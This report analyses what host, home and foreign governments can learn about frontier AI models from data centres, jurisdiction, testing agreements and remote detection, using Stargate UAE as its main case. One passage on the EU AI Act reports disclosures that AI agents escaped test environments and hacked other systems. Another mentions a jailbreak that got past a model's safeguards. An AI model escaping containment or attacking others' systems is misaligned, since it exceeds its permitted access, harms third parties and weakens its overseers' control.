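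The government hasn't announced any of this. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't find out how close the plan was to being final. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

The new layout should limit the damage from a single successful strike. On one campus, an attack on a shared power line or substation might stop several gigawatts of computing. With separate sites and power supplies, an attacker would have to succeed several times to do the same damage. Sites farther from the air base may also be less likely to be damaged by attacks meant for the troops.

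Spreading sites would help much less in a long war. The Emirates are about the size of Austria, and Iran has already hit sites in two parts of the Gulf. Each new site would need its own air defences, whereas buildings on a single campus can share them. RUSI says one of Iran's aims is to use up the Gulf states' air-defence stocks, and defending more sites could use them up faster.

The one-gigawatt first phase is also staying at the location Iran claims to show on its map. Until the later sites open, most of the Emirates' frontier-scale computing power will be in one place, though better protected than in the original design.

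Building underground reduces the danger from drones but is expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might disable one another's AI projects, argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. It estimates that burying a project deep enough could push its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Expanding a buried site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult, and training runs grow that much in about 17 months. The Emirates seem to be planning to put only some of the buildings underground.

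### Spreading within a country

For an American developer, the ordinary dangers are storms, power failures, accidents and sabotage. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites a survey in which 79% of 97 data-centre markets faced acute risks from floods, wind, wildfires and similar hazards. According to the report, physical attacks on American sites are likely to come more often from people in the country than from foreign states. These dangers are mostly local, so a single event is unlikely to hit two sites hundreds of miles apart.

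The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends spreading data centres among American regions for this reason. The country's size makes that fairly easy. Texas has its own electricity grid, so a blackout in Ohio needn't affect a site in Abilene. The Modern War Institute thinks that sites inside the United States or China also have some protection from foreign military attack, except for the most aggressive strategic attacks.

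Spreading sites does little to protect against failures in software that the sites share. In October 2025, a fault at an AWS data centre in northern Virginia caused more than 6.5 million website outages, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. A developer that ran all its sites with the same control software could lose them all at once, whether they were in five American states or five countries.

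Spreading training across sites also doesn't provide spare capacity. The American Security Project describes full protection as a complete duplicate of the power, cooling and AI hardware. Few developers would leave a second set of chips idle, and a replacement would be hard to rent in an emergency because only about 1% of American data-centre space is available. In the worked example, the developer uses all five sites all the time, so losing any of them slows its training.

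Spreading training across sites in one country doesn't change which government can inspect them. Chips in Texas, Ohio and Georgia are all under American jurisdiction. But spreading could make the training harder for foreign governments to follow. If a developer divided a gigawatt evenly among a dozen sites, each would be below 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI finds data centres below that size hard to spot.

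### Spreading across borders

RUSI makes the best case for spreading sites across borders. When the drones hit, AWS advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict. Ukraine kept expanding its online public services during Russian attacks, and Estonia keeps a "data embassy", a store of government data on servers in Luxembourg. A small country beside a dangerous neighbour cannot get the same protection by spreading sites within its own borders.

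These examples involve data and online services, which can move in hours. A frontier training run can move only if another site already has enough free chips. Putting sites in different countries also doesn't necessarily protect them. Iran damaged Amazon sites in two countries on the same day, so AWS's customers needed to move away from the war, not just across one border.

Suppose each of a developer's five American sites has an independent 2% chance of going out of action during a training run. The chance of losing at least one is 9.6%. If the developer replaces one with a foreign site that has a 10% risk, that chance rises to 17%. The chance of losing all five was already negligible, so the developer gets more interruptions and almost no extra protection.

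The foreign site helps only if something could stop all the American ones, such as a major war or a national ban on large training runs. Even then, the developer would keep just a fifth of its chips. A site in Canada or Australia might be as safe as one in Texas, in which case the number of interruptions would hardly change.

Defences vary widely between host countries. The Modern War Institute warns that Russia could threaten data centres in northern Europe, and that in a wider war Beijing might press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their data centres there. Malaysia could do this by government order, without physically damaging the sites.

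It is also unclear who would defend the site. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if a conflict shuts them down. A host country may protect its own power stations first. American ownership can attract an attack, as the Iranian list of companies showed, so an American company's sites in several countries may share a risk that local companies' sites don't.

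Legal restrictions can also make it harder to move work in an emergency. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* cites a Reuters report about an Emirati insurance platform that wanted to move work abroad after the strikes. It first needed a regulator's approval, because local rules required insurance data to stay in the country. A training run would probably contain less data of that kind, but export controls could restrict where a developer sends the weights.

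For the United States, spreading sites at home probably gives most of the available protection with less political difficulty than spreading them abroad. The tradeoff is different for the European Union or a group of middle powers, whose members may not have room to place sites at a safe distance within their own borders.

Resilience also makes it harder for governments to halt a dangerous run. If training can survive the loss of any one site, a host government acting alone could only slow the work by shutting down its site. The developer's home state could still order it to stop everywhere.

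## What does a host government learn from a site on its soil?

A host government usually learns a lot about the data centre itself, roughly what work is done there, and almost nothing about the models. It has to rely on what it can measure from outside the computer halls and on what the companies inside will tell it. It can stop the work without knowing what it is, by cutting off the electricity.

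### From the electricity meter to the model

A large data centre needs building permits, a power supply and imported chips, so the host's officials handle much of the evidence about its size. In the Emirates, state-owned utilities supply the electricity, and customs officers can count the chips as they arrive.

A host that knows a site's chip count can work out the largest training run the site could do. The chips due in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could do about 1.3×10^27 operations in 90 days at a third of their top speed, which is between two and three times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to hold about 2 million H100 equivalents in early 2028, which would raise the maximum to about 10^28 operations. The host would know that no larger run could have taken place there, but not whether anyone had tried one of that size.

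A site's electricity use gives some clues about whether it is doing training or inference. The chips in a large training run work in step, so power use may drop and recover sharply when they all pause to exchange data or save a copy of the weights. Power use for inference is more likely to rise and fall with customers' daily activity. These patterns are inferred from how training works, and a developer could easily blur them, since batteries smooth out sharp swings and serving customers in many time zones flattens the daily cycle. The second stage of training is even harder to recognise, because much of it is inference.

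Test results may never pass through the site. A developer can copy partly trained weights to California in minutes and test them there, so a host that watched every chip in Abu Dhabi might not see any tests. A host that sees a run end also can't tell whether the developer will sell the model, keep it for its own researchers or abandon it, and a model that goes on sale three months later may have been trained at another site. A host learns about released models mainly by using them, as any other customer does.

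### Whose orders a company must obey

A government can also order companies to tell it more. Which companies it can order depends on two principles of international law, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies to data centres. Territorial jurisdiction covers conduct on a state's soil and some conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within the state. Nationality jurisdiction applies to a state's citizens and companies even when they are abroad.

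At Stargate UAE, the Emirates can give orders to everyone on the site, including OpenAI and Oracle. The United States can give orders to those two companies, but not to G42 as long as G42 is an Emirati company.

The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, is the best-known case of conflict between the two principles. It requires technology companies to hand over customer information that investigators subpoena in a criminal case, even if it is stored abroad, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). If a suspect keeps files on an American company's servers in Abu Dhabi, American prosecutors can send their order to the company's head office without asking the Emirates. If Emirati law forbids releasing the files, the company has to break one country's law or hope that the two governments settle the matter. Richardson and colleagues think Washington would probably have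 to negotiate such claims with host states, as it has since the Act passed. China has similar laws. The Emirates and other countries thought these laws weakened their control over their own data.

The CLOUD Act illustrates why a home state is better placed than a host to demand information about what OpenAI is training, although the Act is a tool for criminal cases and doesn't give the US government a standing right to that information. The people who have the test results mostly work in the home state, where courts can punish them for refusing. An Emirati court could fine OpenAI's local business or close the site, but it would struggle to make an engineer in San Francisco hand over a file.

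### Who runs 775 data centres

Richardson and colleagues studied how often data centres outside the United States have a foreign operator. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services from it.

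| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects but many of the most expensive ones, and they account for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator is known. Richardson and colleagues conclude that a country doesn't secure control over its computing just by building data centres at home, because foreign companies may run them. They also caution that a legal claim gives the US government control only if it can enforce the claim, which depends partly on the company's cooperation and on agreements with other states.

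The United States could claim jurisdiction over an estimated 76% of the world's computing capacity, made up of the 54% on its own soil plus 48% of the remaining 46%. For AI the share is probably higher. If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States and 10% is in China, and American companies run 56% of the rest, the US share would be about 82%.

Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals, and more than a third of the investment has no known operator. The researchers also started from a list of well-known cloud companies, so they may have recognised American operators more readily than obscure local ones. Their estimate that foreign companies run 53% of the investment seems slightly too high, because it appears to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them it would be about 49%. These problems probably don't change the broad result,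 but the study measures which governments could give orders, not what any government has learned.

### What the operator sees and what encryption hides

Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records for governments and check whether AI companies do what they have promised. An operator can only report what it sees, though, and that depends on its job. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the Stargate UAE site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The companies' roles suggest the following division of knowledge:

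| Company | Role | What it can probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Khazna | Develops the buildings | Power use, cooling, who enters |
| G42 | Probably owns the chips | Their number, location and condition |
| Oracle | Operates the site with OpenAI | Which jobs run, on how many chips, for how long |
| OpenAI | Operator and developer | All of the jobs, plus weights, test results and plans |

G42 may see more than its row suggests. Semafor reports that G42's data centres in the Emirates have monitoring that can detect changes in computing levels, which might indicate that a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This is good evidence that an Emirati company can spot a large training run in a data centre it runs itself. It is less clear whether G42 could do so at Stargate UAE, where American companies will run the computers.

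The Emirati government can probably find out what G42 knows, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. A host government with no such connection to a company on the site would have to ask for the information or pass a law requiring companies to report it.

Encryption protects the contents of computing work much better than it hides the work itself. If OpenAI encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys, G42 may see that a very large file exists but can't read it. G42 can still count the chips and measure how heavily they are used. Weights are harder to protect while in use. A host that stole them from the chips could run its own tests on the model, but that would be espionage rather than access that comes with hosting.

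Contracts can protect some of what encryption leaves visible by forbidding the operator to examine the developer's jobs or talk about them. A lawful order from the host government usually overrides these terms, so they mainly keep information from a government that hasn't demanded it.

### The terms in Abu Dhabi

The published terms for the Abu Dhabi campus mostly concern what the US government can see. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) announced that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and for approved cloud providers, and promised to improve checks on customers' identities.

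In November 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called this mandate vague and urged the department to publish the details.

In February 2026, G42 announced plans to build a "Common Operating Picture", a continuous record of where its American-designed chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also planned to track computing work cryptographically, down to individual tokens. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. Combs (2026) reported in *White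 House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg also described the system as voluntary. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that gives American partners a real-time view.

If the monitoring works as planned, the US government will learn a lot about the site and something about the work done there. But the monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised users, such as a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary. Counting tokens could show how heavily an authorised customer uses the chips, but not what its newest model can do.

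The voluntary system became more important in July 2026, when BIS dropped the licence requirement for many buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips without a licence. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep their status.

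Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the change leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, because the government had used licences to impose security conditions. That seems right for chips that no longer need a licence. Washington still has some other sources of information and control. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, and its restrictions on particular users and uses still apply. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it also gained the right to audit how G42 uses Microsoft's technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

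G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW relays. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and G42 declined to comment. If a sale made G42 an American company, the United States would gain nationality jurisdiction over the builder of the Abu Dhabi campus and probable owner of its chips. To secure their chip supply, the Emirates would have given the United States a stronger legal claim on the site. They would still have territorial jurisdiction, but they would no longer have an Emirati company at the centre of the project.

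Neither government seems to have announced any term that entitles the Emirates to see OpenAI's test results or unreleased models. But the July rule gives the Emirati government another way to learn about frontier AI, since its agencies, including the defence ministry, can now import advanced chips for themselves. If they hire people who can train and test strong models, they may learn a lot about what such models can do, even if the country doesn't host OpenAI.

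### What OpenAI offers other hosts

Stargate UAE is the first project in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments, which it runs in coordination with Washington, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. OpenAI offers to help partner countries build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and keep improving its security and safety controls. OpenAI lists the security of its models first when it describes how it will protect these projects. That priority gives OpenAI reason to keep the host's officials away from the models' weights.

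Britain's agreement with OpenAI also seems to be mainly about using AI. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI and U.K. Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation* describes a memorandum on economic and social benefits, with plans to explore uses in public services and private companies.

OpenAI doesn't list early access to unreleased models among the benefits it advertises to host governments, though a host could have negotiated for it in a confidential contract. The clearest public promise of early access went to the US, OpenAI's home country. In June 2026, George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with countries, said the company would let the US government assess its models before release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. He was referring to a voluntary process that Trump had just created by executive order. The promise didn't depend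 on where OpenAI had trained the models.

### Hosts that agree not to look

A host government can also choose to know less about a site by letting it operate as a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data centre that stands in one country but is under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. The first was Estonia's in Luxembourg, which the two countries agreed in 2017.

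Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to many countries and companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, would let private data centres hold a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Of the three proposed types of hub, the "private" type would be operated by a guest country alone, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). Saudi courts might keep a role in the "extended" type, but how that would work is an open question, according to Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*.

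The draft doesn't seem to have become law. Introl, a data-centre contractor, reported in December 2025 that the government hadn't published a final text and was expected to do so in early 2026. In June, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a weaker source, said the draft was still under review. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) didn't include it among the new Saudi policies it named. There seems to have been no public report of its adoption by early December 2026.

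If the law passed, the Saudi government would still know where a private hub was and how much electricity it used. It would presumably give up the right to demand logs, weights or customer records. The guest country's courts would have that right instead. An American developer training there would no longer risk the host using its own laws to gain access to the model, but the host could still use spies.

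Countries that compete for data centres may attract more of them by promising not to look at what happens inside. This makes it harder for any one host to insist on seeing more, because the developer can build its next site in a country that asks for less.

### Does hosting bring influence?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the best case that a host government does learn from a site on its soil. They expect hosts to have a say over safety evaluations. A host can also tax a site's operators, make cloud companies work with local partners, and encourage those companies to pass on skills. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point out that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya is still largely a foreign operation, and that the models running there would fall behind without the developer's updates.

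The Emirates are the best test so far of what a government gains from hosting. In just over a year, they went from needing a licence for every advanced chip to being able to import chips for government agencies without one. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from hosting, because they also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and supported it in the war with Iran. At least in public, they bargained for chips, and there is no known case of a host using a data centre to obtain a developer's test results.

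A host that wanted those results could require them as a condition of its permits, but it would need staff who could understand them and would have to be ready to lose the site if the developer refused. For now, the US government could also retaliate by restricting chips, a risk G42 is presumably aware of because of the April 2027 deadline. The evidence therefore suggests that hosting can bring money, jobs and some bargaining power, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that hosting shows a government what frontier models can do.

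The European Union is in a stronger position to ask developers for information, since few would want to lose its customers. It would have this power even if no frontier models were trained within its borders.

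## What do governments learn from developers directly?

The US government looks best placed to get test results from developers, because most frontier developers are US companies and so fall under its jurisdiction. But in January 2025 it ended its only general requirement for developers to report to it. Since then it has relied mainly on companies agreeing to share results, backed from June 2026 by the threat of export controls.

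### The duty Washington gave up

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to giving the US government a full view of what American AI could do. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any training run, planned or under way, of more than 10^26 operations, a fifth of what Grok 4 took. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. Because the order covered planned runs, officials would have heard about some models before training began. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at top speed, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

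Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. He called the requirement to share test results one of his predecessor's most "radical practices", as Loesel (2026) notes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it, and probably few training runs had passed the threshold by then. So we don't know how well the reporting requirement would have worked on models like today's.

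### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models from companies that agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write attack code, which makes it hard for testers to tell whether it is able to.

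Meta isn't among the five companies. Those that have signed presumably still decide which models to submit and when, since the agreements are voluntary.

A month later, Trump added another voluntary channel. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding flaws in software that criminals could use it as a weapon. Trump's order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework for such models. It works like this:

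1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models pass it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model still under development passes.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The framework gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its first outside release, regardless of when training ended. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, uses it for its own research and plans to give it to partners on 1 June. It could wait until 2 May to give the government access, two months after finishing the model. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model could be exceptionally good at biology or AI research and still fall below it.

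In August, the White House said the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, 28 groups ranging from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both writes the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments.

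### How voluntary is it?

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, in the second week of June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default.

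The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument. A company that fears losing its foreign customers overnight has good reason to show officials a model early.

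The episode is less reassuring about what the government knew. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department acted by private letter, apparently after concerns about a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy. If that's right, officials learned of the problem after release from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, even though CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. Perhaps CAISI hadn't tested Fable 5, or had missed the jailbreak, or had thought it minor. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's analysis, found no risk in it beyond those that other public models pose.

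### Auditors, states and Congress

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them:

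- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline, and none of these promises involves sending their findings to the government. Officials may ask for the findings anyway, since the director of national intelligence chairs the task force. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026)). The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

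California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

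That last duty covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. California's emergency office therefore has a legal right to some information about unreleased models that the federal government gets only by agreement. But the office receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, not the model or the full test results, and a company could write that summary without revealing much about any particular model.

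| Arrangement | What a government receives | Before release? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models to test, sometimes without safeguards | Yes | No |
| Federal framework | Access to models above a secret hacking threshold | Up to 30 days before partners | No |
| White House Accord | Nothing, under the dated promises | No | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Partly | Yes |

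No general federal rule now seems to require a developer to tell the government when it starts a large training run, where the chips are, or which finished models it hasn't released. Three proposals in Congress could change some of this. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

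The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Depending on their access, the evaluators might see models that a company had no plans to release, which pre-release tests would miss. None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Why Brussels can ask about a model trained in Texas

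The European Union has broader legal powers to demand information about frontier models than the US government currently uses. Like other product-safety law, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The act's preamble says that developers must respect EU copyright rules regardless of where the training took place. A developer that moved a training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi would therefore have the same duties unless it kept the finished model off the EU market.

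The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A training run the size of Grok 4's would pass it after 2% of the computation, which is on the second day of a 90-day run. Since developers plan such runs well in advance, the Commission should hear about a model meant for Europe before training starts or soon afterwards. That is earlier than any American arrangement now guarantees, but the Commission can tell little about what a model will be able to do from notice of a large run.

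The Commission can get more detail by requesting a model's technical documentation, which must cover the computation used and the test results. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

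These powers are weakest for models that stay inside a company. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, as long as they aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. In most cases, a developer could therefore keep its strongest model for its own researchers without having any obligations to the EU under the act.

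A dispute over that exemption has begun. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law does not cover this testing.

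The Commission could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and an agent that attacks a stranger's computer is plainly operating outside the laboratory. The companies could reply that they meant the tests to be closed. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. If the Commission wins the argument, it may be able to see some of the testing inside American laboratories. So far, it knows of the incidents largely because the companies disclosed them.

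### Britain's access, and who got Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers to volunteer them, and for a long time they did. In April it tested a preview of Mythos and found that it was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article also quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as saying that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. Although no frontier models are known to be trained in Britain, it was therefore producing its own evidence about a model that most governments couldn't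 use.

Other European governments got much less access. The Decoder reports that officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies spoke to Politico about Mythos in April, and that only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic, though it could not test the model. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success, while OpenAI shared its own cyber model with the Commission's AI Office (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). When Anthropic did offer access, the two sides still had to settle how much access the company would get to the EU's systems while the EU used Mythos (*Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September.

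| Model | US government | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Yes, through Anthropic's partner programme | Yes, by agreement | No, despite requests |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Agencies among the approved users | Yes, testing by July | From September, after months of talks |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Comparable US organisations had it early | Not before release | No |

The table may leave out some governments. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), Anthropic had extended the preview to about 200 organisations by June but didn't name the newest 150, which were in 15 countries. Some of those 150 could be public agencies.

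Anthropic didn't explain why it kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before launch, which the Financial Times said had never happened with a major model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By then, Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

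The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access. It is unclear how long that permission will last. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

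No official or company cited where Anthropic had trained the model as a reason for these decisions. Britain got access through its testing expertise and good relations with developers, and briefly lost it when Washington objected. A data centre in Britain wouldn't obviously have helped, since the White House sent its request to the companies. The EU's new powers didn't guarantee access either, although Anthropic might find them harder to resist if it sold the model widely in Europe.

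### What Beijing can require

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government. Inspectors can demand explanations of the training data and of how the algorithms work. The assessments deal largely with political and illegal content, so they may reveal less about whether a model can hack a power station.

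The Chinese government has much broader powers under its security laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies seek data. Both requirements apply whether or not a model is on sale. A Chinese developer would find it very hard to refuse such a request, and it has no independent court likely to side with it.

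These powers also matter when Chinese companies train models abroad. If Alibaba trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, its managers and most of its engineers are still in China, and they can presumably copy the weights home. The Chinese government could demand the model or its test results from Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou without involving Malaysia. This is an inference from the law, because there is little public evidence of how often the government makes such demands or what it does with the answers. Officials may know everything they could ask for, or they may have asked for very little, as the US government did for much of 2025.

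The American framework does not let Washington see this work. It relies on cooperation from developers and leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. CAISI can download and test an open Chinese model on the day it comes out, but neither CAISI nor any other foreign agency can make the developer share its next model before release.

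## What can a government detect at sites it neither hosts nor regulates?

A government with no legal power over a developer or its data centres can still find most very large data centres and estimate their electrical power, but it learns little about the work inside. It learns about the models mainly from the ones developers release. The US government is in this position with sites in China, and the Chinese government is in the same position with nearly all American sites.

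| Source | What it shows | Level of the capability picture |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Size, power, building progress | Sites |
| Power and building permits | Planned size, owner, backup power | Sites |
| Chip sales and location checks | How many chips exist and where they are | Sites |
| Published models | Test results, sometimes the computation used | Capabilities of released models |
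| Espionage and shared intelligence | Almost anything, but unpredictably | All four |

### From cooling fans to chips

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so an analyst can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI does this with commercial satellite images:

1. Find a building with cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.
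2. Count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate from the specifications of similar products how much heat each unit can remove.
3. Adjust the total for heat from lights and power supplies, which leaves the power available for computing.
4. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where other evidence was available for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases. The method failed badly at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings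 can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside to measure.

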